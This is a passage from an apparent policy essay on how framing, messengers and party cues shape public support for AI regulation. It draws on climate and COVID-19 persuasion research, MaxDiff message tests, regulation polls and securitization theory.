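Hart and Nisbet explained this by motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret information in ways that protect existing beliefs. In their account, Republican readers look for a reason not to be persuaded, and they find one when the farmers live in France. Consistent with this, Republicans said they identified less with the distant farmers, and people who identified less with the farmers supported climate policy less.

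The explanation is plausible, but the sample was very small for a claim about one party. The result for Republicans, like Feinberg and Willer's for conservatives, is an estimate for one point on the political scale, and probably only about a dozen people per group were further right. Jack Zhou's *Boomerangs versus javelins* also reports widespread backfire among Republicans who read various arguments for acting on climate change. Those readers also became less ambivalent, so the messages seem to have hardened their views.

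Larger experiments on other issues have mostly not found backfire. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) enrolled more than 10,100 people in five experiments and tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarized topics where backfire seemed likely. No correction made people believe the false claim more strongly. Hart and Nisbet, however, studied support for policy rather than belief in facts, and someone can accept a correction about emissions and still oppose a tax on them.

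Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, came closer to testing political persuasion. In three large survey experiments, they gave people information that conflicted with their existing views, under conditions that should have favoured backlash, and found none. People on both sides moved in the direction of the information they read. An erratum corrects several participant counts and a misprinted table but does not change the conclusion.

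*Searching for the backfire effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) noted that recent studies had failed to find the effect even under favourable conditions. When researchers do find people clinging harder to a belief that fits their politics, they find it in subgroups, and not consistently in the same ones. One would expect this pattern if many of the positive results were due to chance, because a researcher who divides a sample by party, education and knowledge has many opportunities to find a group whose beliefs moved the wrong way.

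The climate meta-analysis by Rode and colleagues is also evidence that climate messages don't routinely backfire among conservatives. Messages in favour of climate action moved conservatives by an average of 0.07 standard deviations in the intended direction, and liberals by 0.09. But the average effect on support for policies was only 0.01 across all participants. Campaigners therefore probably have more reason to worry that a climate message will have no effect on anyone than that it will anger conservatives.

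Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath reached a similar conclusion in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016). They ran two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. Some participants read the usual argument that climate policy reduces the risks of climate change. Others read that it would bring innovation and jobs, build better communities or improve public health. The researchers then measured participants' support for government policy and two kinds of willingness to take personal action.

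None of the alternative arguments did significantly better than the usual one, among sceptics or anyone else. Some of the larger estimated effects on sceptics were reductions in support, but these could have been due to chance. The researchers had copied much of the wording and one of the outcomes from an earlier study that found such arguments effective, so differences in materials do not obviously explain why the results differed.

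Bernauer and McGrath suggested that people in experiments are already "pre-treated" because they have heard so many claims about climate change that one more paragraph makes little difference. They recommended that policymakers stick to the usual argument about climate risk, because money and public attention are limited and scientists and governments have already invested heavily in it. However, the comparison was between frames, so finding that other frames did no better than the usual argument doesn't show that the usual argument is useless.

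Opponents' messages may be more powerful. Another team tested four frames for climate action (national security, public health, Christian stewardship and economic opportunity) in an experiment that also included a message denying climate change. The four frames had little or no effect, while the denial message reduced belief in climate change and support for cutting emissions, particularly among conservatives. The national security and Christian stewardship frames resemble the security and moral frames for AI, and neither did much to counter the denial message.

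### Who delivers the message

The 2010 researchers also suggested that the security article caused anger because it came from the wrong messenger. *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) tested this idea on 1,850 Americans. Participants read about either the environmental or the security dangers of climate change, in a text attributed to climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or no particular source.

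Readers were more likely to regard climate change as a threat to national security when the security message came from military leaders than when it had no named source, but they were no more likely to support laws promoting renewable energy. When the message came from Republican leaders, fewer readers thought climate change was a hoax, and support for the laws rose slightly, though chance could explain that rise (p = 0.08). When it came from Democratic leaders, readers became less sure that climate change was happening. Surprisingly, the message reduced support for the laws when it came from climate scientists.

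Bolsen and colleagues made eight comparisons with an unattributed message on each of seven outcomes, for a total of 56 tests before splitting the sample by party. Chance alone would produce about three significant results. They reported at least nine, which suggests that some of the messengers mattered, but we can't tell which of those results to trust. They also analyzed Republicans and Democrats separately without testing whether the two groups responded differently, which is the problem Data Colada warned about.

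Among Republicans, the environmental message increased belief that climate change is a hoax when it came from Democratic leaders, but increased belief in the environmental threat when an otherwise identical message came from Republican leaders. Such a backfire would be a response to the speaker, so rewriting the argument wouldn't prevent it.

### How climate change became a party issue

Party cues can also work over several years. According to polling that Hart and Nisbet cite, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether humans are the main cause of warming grew from 16 percentage points in 2003 to 29 in 2008. Scientists were becoming more certain during those years, so a lack of evidence does not explain the widening gap well.

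Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, traced much of the change to signals from politicians. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001 to 2014. They used software to measure the content of news stories over the same period, including messages from each party's leaders, and looked for associations between that content and scepticism.

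Changes in scepticism about climate science, including among Republicans, were associated especially with cues from Democrats. The researchers argue that Republicans learned from the news that climate change was a Democratic cause and became more sceptical in response. Voters can therefore form a position by reacting to the other party's cues, even if their own leaders say little. In an earlier study of more than 8,000 news stories, the same two researchers found that Democratic messages on climate change were more common and more consistent than Republican ones.

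Such timelines can't rule out that something else drove both the news and the polls, or that Democrats spoke up because Republicans were becoming sceptical. To get better evidence of cause and effect, Merkley and Stecula ran a survey experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, and they report that it supported their account.

Their account has critics because it seems to understate the fossil fuel industry's responsibility. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on who is to blame for climate denial, Merkley and Stecula wrote that there was relatively little evidence that the industry's misinformation campaign "directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way." But the campaign could have influenced millions of voters indirectly, by persuading a few dozen politicians and commentators, and this would have left little trace in a study of what voters saw in the news. Their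 account and the one that blames the industry could therefore both be partly right.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared doubts about climate change with doubts about evolution to separate leaders' influence from a general conservative distrust of science. Exposure to political news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution, which politicians discuss far less. If conservatives simply disliked scientific conclusions that clashed with their worldview, exposure to news should have mattered about as much for both. Tesler also found that opinion on global warming changed with the amount of ideological rhetoric over time and between countries.

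A policy's name can act as a party cue. In an experiment with 1,203 residents of the rural western United States, calling a package of climate and economic policies "the Green New Deal", a name people associated with Democrats, reduced support for it by 9.1 percentage points. Adding a frame suited to the audience, a description of how climate change would affect their region, didn't remove the effect.

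*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) concludes from this literature that climate change is now so absorbed into partisan identity that ordinary methods are very unlikely to build a consensus. That may be too pessimistic about how well arguments persuade. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether cues from party leaders weaken persuasive messages in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), using 48 messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message.

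The messages worked about as well with the opposing cue as without it. Rand explained in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* that people treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and confirmed the result.

Party cues can still defeat a policy even when the argument for it keeps its full effect. Suppose a Republican president opposes the imaginary AI rule, which half of Republicans support. If that opposition lowers Republican support by 8 points and Frame B still adds its usual 6, support would be 42% without the frame and 48% with it, well short of the 55% that Republican senators required.

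### COVID-19 and the limits of a health frame

If a health frame could keep an issue out of party politics, it should have done so with COVID-19. Climate campaigners have to persuade people that a distant environmental problem affects their health, but nobody had to persuade them that COVID-19 did. Its victims were often neighbours or relatives, and doctors were on television every night.

In *Elusive Consensus* (2020), Jon Green and colleagues studied tweets by members of Congress from the first months of 2020. They measured polarization by how accurately a computer could predict an author's party from a tweet's words and date. Democrats discussed COVID-19 more often and emphasized the threats to public health and workers, while Republicans emphasized China and businesses more. Polarization peaked in mid-February, before most Americans had changed their daily lives.

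The public also divided by party. In March 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans saw the virus as a major threat to the health of the US population. By July, the figures were 85% and 46%. Concern rose in both parties, but the gap between them grew from 26 points to 39, which is roughly the effect Frame A has in the imaginary electorate.

Shana Gadarian, Sara Wallace Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans in late March 2020. Republicans reported less concern about COVID-19 than Democrats and were less likely to follow official health advice, but they were more supportive of restrictions on trade and movement across borders. Party predicted people's answers more consistently than anything else the researchers measured. The two parties' leaders had been describing different problems, which may explain why their voters wanted different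 remedies. But surveys alone can't show that the leaders caused this, because voters and politicians may have been reacting to the same things, such as early outbreaks in heavily Democratic cities.

Experiments give better evidence that leaders mattered. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Sophia Pink, Robb Willer and colleagues showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of the vaccine from Republican leaders, an endorsement from Democratic leaders, or neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic one and 5.7% higher than the neutral group. The Democratic endorsement made Republicans less inclined than the neutral group to encourage others to get vaccinated.

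In a field experiment in October 2021, Bradley Larsen and colleagues randomly chose which counties would see a 27-second YouTube advertisement in which Trump recommended the vaccine. They estimated that the advertisement led to about 103 extra vaccinations per county, or some 104,000 across 1,014 counties. The campaign cost about $100,000, or only about a dollar per extra vaccination, but the increase was small compared with the tens of millions of Americans who were still unvaccinated.

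Message frames without party leaders had narrower effects. Early in 2021, Daniel Freeman and colleagues randomly assigned 18,855 adults in the United Kingdom to read one of ten texts about COVID-19 vaccination. Among the 12,463 who were willing to be vaccinated and the 2,932 who were doubtful, no text changed hesitancy. Among the 3,460 who were strongly hesitant, a text about the personal benefits lowered hesitancy by 1.49 points more than basic vaccine information did, on a scale from 7 to 35. It also lowered hesitancy by about one point more than texts about the benefits to other people did.

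American experiments published the same year suggested the opposite. Erin James and colleagues tested messages on 4,361 people, then the promising ones on another 5,014. Appeals to protecting others, and to how others would judge the unvaccinated, increased people's intentions to get vaccinated, and the appeal to protecting others worked even on people generally hesitant about vaccines. The two teams used different control texts and outcomes, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But a campaigner who read only one of the studies would have come away confident about whether to appeal to self-interest or to duty, and the choice would have depended on which study they read.

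### From climate and COVID-19 to AI

The finding about messengers probably carries over to AI, since it isn't specific to climate. Republicans were more receptive to Republican speakers in both the climate and vaccine experiments. The risk that voters will treat a bill's name or a single famous sponsor as a party cue probably carries over too. They are less likely to see a party cue in a bill with one sponsor from each party, like the AI Kill Switch Act.

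The COVID-19 surveys also suggest that a security frame may convince people that AI threatens national security without making them want tests and standards. Military leaders in Bolsen and colleagues' experiment raised the perceived threat without raising support for the laws, and Republicans in 2020 preferred closing borders over following health advice. Voters who come to see AI as a Chinese threat might reasonably want export controls and a faster American programme, with fewer rules at home.

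Other findings may apply less well to AI, because opinion on it is newer and less divided by party. In 2025, Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Bernauer and McGrath thought framing might still work on people who know little about an issue or have mixed feelings about it, and many people fit that description on AI. Disappointing results from climate experiments, including the recent megastudies, could therefore understate how much framing can affect opinion on AI. For the same reason, opponents' frames and party cues could also have more effect than they do on climate change. President Trump has already called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and if Merkley and Stecula are right, loud Democratic support for AI rules could push Republicans away even without such remarks.

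The AI industry is also an unusual messenger. Several leaders of AI companies have said that their product might kill everyone, or something close to that, and have continued to build it. Oil companies didn't generally give such warnings about their own product. A warning that seems to go against the speaker's interests can be especially persuasive, which is one of Bolsen and colleagues' explanations for why Republican leaders were effective messengers on climate change. But listeners may instead take the warning as a boast about how powerful the product is, or as an attempt to get rules that would burden smaller competitors. The conservatives in Engagious's focus groups weren't impressed by executives' warnings. None of the climate or COVID-19 experiments above tested a messenger who was warning about their own product, so they offer little help in predicting how most people will respond.

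Voters also had personal reasons to resent climate policies, which can raise fuel bills, and COVID-19 rules, which closed schools and required people to wear masks. Requiring a handful of companies to test their most capable AI models would barely affect the average voter, so resistance should be weaker, at least until the rules delay a product people want or threaten jobs in their town.

If Hart and Nisbet's result is real, it favours examples of harm close to home, because people identify more easily with a local teenager harmed by a chatbot or a neighbour whose electricity bill is rising than with the victims of a future catastrophe. But those examples point towards laws on children's products and data centres, so a coalition built on them could win all its demands without getting frontier models tested.

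## AI risk as a safety problem

A law on chatbots for children, a law on testing frontier models, and a ban on building machines that might escape human control can all be called AI safety measures. But their supporters have different victims in mind, and someone who wants one of these laws may not care much about the others.

People who worry about extinction or loss of control see everyone as a potential victim, although no such disaster has happened yet. They want limits on the AI systems companies may build, or at least a reliable way to switch those systems off. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems.

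Treating AI risk as a product safety problem draws attention to identifiable victims. In focus groups described in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides news reports had linked to chatbots. The usual remedies are those for any dangerous product, such as warnings, age limits and lawsuits. Parents and grandparents are natural supporters, and they come from both parties. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summer survey of 1,320 adults, 66% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online. For jobs, the figures were 66% and 50%. Concern about children may therefore be less partisan than concern about jobs, though the difference between the two party gaps could be due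 to chance.

Standards for testing frontier models protect people from whatever the tests look for, so supporters don't have to agree on who is at risk or from what. One may worry about a bioweapon and another about a rogue model. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of each party supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release. But supporters could disagree about what to test for once somebody has to write the tests, because a test of whether a model can help make a virus won't show whether it encourages a lonely teenager to trust it more than his parents.

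### Ranking the dangers

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe mostly shouldn't talk about it, at least with the general public. They argue that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They took these ideas from research on other subjects, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown directly that the same psychology explains reactions to AI.

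In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, a polling method in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst items from a short list. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random.

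Suppose a participant sees messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction. She picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two choices settle five of the six comparisons, because jobs ranks above the other three messages and extinction ranks below the other three. Only the order of children and weapons remains unknown. This makes MaxDiff efficient, and it avoids a common problem with ratings, where some people give everything a high mark.

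In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message that appeared 100 times, with 40 "most" choices and 10 "least" choices, would score 0.30. In the real test, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking should be fairly precise.

Messages about jobs ranked highest on average, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons did moderately well overall, and better with Trump voters and the oldest participants than with other groups. Participants aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, while those aged 25 to 34 were the most receptive to messages about inequality.

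Existential risk came last of the six themes overall. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It came fourth among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups.

A MaxDiff ranking can't show whether any message changed anyone's opinion. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores must average zero, and some theme has to come last however good the messages are. If four messages would raise support for a testing law by 8, 7, 6 and 5 points, participants who judged them perfectly would put the 5-point message last every time, giving it the lowest possible score, −1. It would get the same score if it raised support by only half a point, or if it reduced support.

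Participants may also be poor judges of which messages would persuade them. In the climate experiment *Green and Good*, people's ratings helped identify messages to avoid but not messages that changed minds. Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could strongly affect its average. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it accounted for the theme's negative average.

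Jobs may also be a weaker cause than the ranking suggests. People in the focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public. They had already concluded from earlier research that everyday harms were the better subject, and they presented the test as validation. They hope that anger about chatbots and jobs will lead to testing requirements, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign could stall after winning only age limits or parental controls.

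A message can be popular with the public and still favor one party. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines in-survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos. Those that attacked corporations for replacing workers with AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One script includes the lines "They work for the bots. We work for you." ITIF, a technology policy think tank, dismisses the whole report in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) as "a Democratic Party messaging document." That objection is fair for some of the questions, such as one that asked voters to choose between help for displaced workers and incentives that would let companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". It is weaker for the videos, because an experiment can measure a real effect whoever paid for it. But since that effect was to raise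 support for Democrats, a Republican senator has little reason to adopt the same frame.

Some Democrats are already building on this concern. Greg Casar, the congressman who suspected OpenAI of negligence, told Transformer in *A secret AI framework won't work* that voters mainly worry about whether AI will devastate their or their children's economic future. The plan he was announcing dealt with unemployment, and a party could carry it out in full without requiring anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

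### Extinction or present harms

Another objection to talk of extinction is that it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's response, notes that a week later the *Washington Post* reported the views of critics who thought the claims were closer to religion than research. Some critics also suspect that AI companies like the subject because it draws attention away from what their products do now.

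The dispute is partly about whose suffering counts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords view that apocalyptic concerns are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. But it also objects that neither side properly describes the harms to poorer countries, such as misinformation in Kenya.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total, run between February and June 2024. Two took place in the United States, and one was split between the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers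 had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. They then asked participants what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they made people think AI was more capable of causing those too, by 0.18 points.

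The second experiment gave the distraction argument its best support. People who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). But in the third experiment, which was larger, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly −0.2 to 0.4, is consistent with a slight distraction effect but not with one as large as the second experiment suggested.

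Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though the question asked how much each would matter if it happened. Perhaps they found extinction hard to picture as a real event, which would fit Trippenbach and colleagues' account of why the subject doesn't engage people.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, so they can't show what happens in a legislature, where committee time is scarce and one bill can displace another. They also don't settle whether stories about present harms reduce concern about extinction.

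There is less evidence about campaigners and politicians, but it doesn't favour the distraction argument. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the argument, has said he was wrong. He thinks people concerned with AI ethics and people concerned with catastrophic risk have often helped each other's causes since 2023, even though they are generally reluctant to work together. Some people who fear extinction have made the opposite complaint, that Republicans came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns about bias and then stopped listening. If they are right, "safety" had become a party cue, much as "the Green New Deal" did.

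### Making a catastrophe believable

Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking shows that extinction is a poor topic for a campaigner with room for only one short message. A longer argument about extinction may work better. In Engagious's focus groups, the Hugging Face break-in made catastrophe seem plausible to conservatives after warnings from company heads had failed to do so.

Engagious began its August script with familiar complaints about jobs, data centres, children and privacy. It then told the story of the break-in, followed by the risks of people using AI to cause a disaster and of AI becoming a threat by itself, and ended with policies. It wanted to gain the audience's trust with problems they already recognized before asking them to believe in an unfamiliar one.

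People in the August groups mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that films make the danger seem like fiction. Engagious suggests that its script gave people a familiar point of reference by admitting that the danger resembles science fiction.

Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly. They preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Both objections are reasons to prefer a short list of concrete duties to a broad promise of oversight.

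Focus groups can reveal such objections, but they can't show how many voters share them. The groups are small, participants hear one another's answers, and a confident speaker can sway the others. Engagious also doesn't report testing the old script on an August group for comparison.

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 provides some evidence about how a longer argument affects people's views when there has been no recent incident. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience asked questions afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause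 extinction or something similarly severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The newcomers didn't dismiss the phrase "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", although Trippenbach and colleagues had used it as an example of a message that most people would dismiss to protect themselves from thoughts of death.

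The 89 respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a talk about extinction, and 93% of them already agreed before it began that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no control group, only about half of the audience completed both surveys, and some may have felt they ought to be persuaded. The result suggests that the argument can persuade people who are willing to listen for an hour, which most voters will never do.

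### From worry to support for rules

Two larger experiments tested whether people who become more worried about AI also want more regulation. In May 2024, communication researchers divided about 3,000 Americans into three groups. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, another read a similar article on its risks, and a control group read only a definition. The articles covered topics such as health care, jobs, education and facial recognition, so the risks were mostly everyday ones.

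On a seven-point scale, the article about risks lowered expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, about a quarter as much. The article about benefits raised expectations by 0.40 points but did not reduce support for regulation. Apparently people can become more hopeful about AI and still want rules for it, which may help in building a coalition that includes enthusiasts.

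Because each article combined several risks, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page. The control group had no article to skip, so the people left in the other groups may have been more patient or interested.

An earlier experiment tested single-sentence messages and found a much smaller effect. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message and 55% among those who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity". The effect may have been smaller because a single sentence tells readers little they haven't already heard, or because the messages were about a different subject.

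Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar gap between people's beliefs and their support for policy. They gave each of 2,142 Americans a short text about how AI could save energy, a text about how much energy it uses, or no text. On scales from −100 to 100, the text about energy use lowered ratings of AI's environmental effect by 29 points but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 5. The text about saving energy raised ratings of the effect by 21 points and reduced support for regulation by about 4, though that reduction could be due to chance.

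In both experiments, a warning changed support for regulation only about a fifth to a quarter as much as it changed beliefs. The climate meta-analysis by Rode and colleagues also found that policy support moved less than belief. A campaigner who tests a message by asking how worried people feel is therefore likely to overestimate how much it will increase support for a bill.

Brodeur and colleagues also attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist, and the choice made almost no difference. This is consistent with the climate and vaccine experiments in which Republican leaders swayed Republicans, because neither a scientist nor a journalist tells voters directly where their party stands.

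### How far does the wording produce the consensus?

Rules for AI are already popular, which helps if warnings add only a little support for them. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of three options: mandatory safety and security standards, a ban on building more powerful systems, and no regulation. It also asked about several forms of review and testing. The party figures below come from its *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording of every question.

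| Option | Chose or supported it | Chose the alternative or opposed it | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, against no regulation | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% |
| Mandatory standards, against a ban | 66% | 21% | 64% | 69% |
| A ban, against no regulation | 63% | 17% | 73% | 56% |
| Required review, against voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
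| Formal review like that for new drugs, against light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. 63% preferred a ban to no regulation, but only 21% preferred it to mandatory standards. Similarly, 57% preferred to keep data centres out of their community when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. Most of the 63% who chose a ban seem to have been rejecting the absence of rules, so the figure is weak evidence that Americans want to stop AI development, though a campaigner could quote it that way.

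The 78% support for standards is probably inflated too. The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but it didn't do that in this question. The description of standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control. The description of no regulation said that users would be responsible for illegal activity, and it mentioned no benefits, such as faster innovation or cheaper products. In an earlier poll, the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 80% chose mandatory standards from four approaches. But that option was also described as preventing bioweapons and cyberattacks, so offering more choices didn't fix the one-sided wording.

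The questions about control were even more leading. In one, voters said whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Someone who doubted the risk but thought Congress should look into it had no good answer. People also tend to agree with survey statements, particularly when they have no firm view. So some of the 84% who agreed may not fear losing control of AI.

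When the institute presented proposals individually with arguments for and against, support was lower, but a majority still backed each one. Support ranged from 55% for working with other countries on shared safety standards to 71% for the testing bill. The proposals differed in substance, so wording alone doesn't explain the range.

Other pollsters have also found large majorities. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in 2025. They were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still supported all five domestic proposals. This is better evidence than answers to a one-sided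 question, because respondents had considered an opposing argument.

The wording has more influence on how far apart the parties appear. The AI Policy Institute's poll found a partisan gap of 17 points on a ban versus no regulation and 12 points on review like that for new drugs, although the institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest gap was 11 points, on export controls. The smaller gaps are also uncertain because, with about 350 voters from each party, chance can move a gap by 8 to 10 points either way. A measured gap of 5 points could really be zero or more than 10.

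The Annenberg survey, which used a probability-based panel instead of volunteers from web panels, had a still wider gap of 22 points. In that survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount. Since Republicans control the White House, some Republicans may have answered "about right" out of loyalty to the president, and some Democrats "too little" out of dislike for him. Even so, only 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much.

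Which voters seem most worried about AI depends on the survey. According to the AI Policy Institute, concern rises steeply with age, with 41% of voters under 35 more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The surveys had different samples and different questions, and a 70-year-old may feel uneasy about AI but still expect the country to cope. A campaign that relied on only one of these surveys could easily target the wrong age group.

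Wording can also turn a mild party difference into a sharp one. When the AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were in favour. In May, the poll in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) offered a choice between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination, and about 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence. Many Republicans might give both answers without contradicting themselves, if they like shared safety standards but don't want them to limit what the United States can do.

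## AI risk as a national security problem

Republicans who like safety standards but don't want them to limit the United States might accept them if campaigners presented them as national defence. Campaigners who try this assume that security language wins over conservatives, that it drives away few liberals, and that the measures it justifies make AI less dangerous. The evidence for these assumptions is uneven, partly because "national security" can mean two different things.

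### How an issue becomes a security issue

The standard account of securitization comes from a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They argued that issues become security issues because of what people say and accept about them. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a state, an economy or a national identity. They called this a securitizing move. If the relevant audience accepts it, the speaker can take exceptional measures that people would not normally tolerate. If the audience doesn't, the issue stays in ordinary politics.

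Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) compares terrorism with road accidents, which kill many more people each year. Governments treat traffic deaths as a normal problem, but since September 2001 they have used terrorism to justify wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

In his earlier essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compared the word "security" to a promise, because saying it is itself an act. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it. Wæver distrusted such claims because people in power can make them for their own purposes. They also give the state a leading role, which he thought was "not always an improvement". Some critics reply that a danger like climate change is serious enough to justify emergency measures, and people who fear that AI could kill everyone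 would presumably say the same about AI.

Securitization theory applies to more than the security frame, because the threat doesn't have to be an enemy. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, also treats warnings about existential risk as securitizing moves. A campaigner who demands an emergency halt because machines may escape human control is securitizing AI through a safety frame. An official can also use a security frame without asking for exceptional measures, for example by inviting companies to volunteer for tests of hacking ability. The Commerce Department came closer to an exceptional measure when it cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) cites visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as another case of successful securitization.

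The theory's weakest part is its account of the audience. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, point out that the 1998 book makes securitization depend on the audience's acceptance but hardly explains who the audience is or how to tell whether it has accepted. There may also be several audiences. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair lacked the British public's support, but he got Parliament's formal approval and could act on that.

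A president who can restrict exports or access to models by executive action may need to persuade only a few officials. A security frame can therefore produce strong measures without a broad coalition, although the next president can easily undo them. *High vs. Low AGI* suggests that abstract threats are easier to securitize because people have no direct experience that contradicts them, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues thought unfamiliar dangers were hard to sell to the public. The disagreement may reflect different audiences, since officials may well act on a threat that does not worry most voters.

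### Misuse and the race with China

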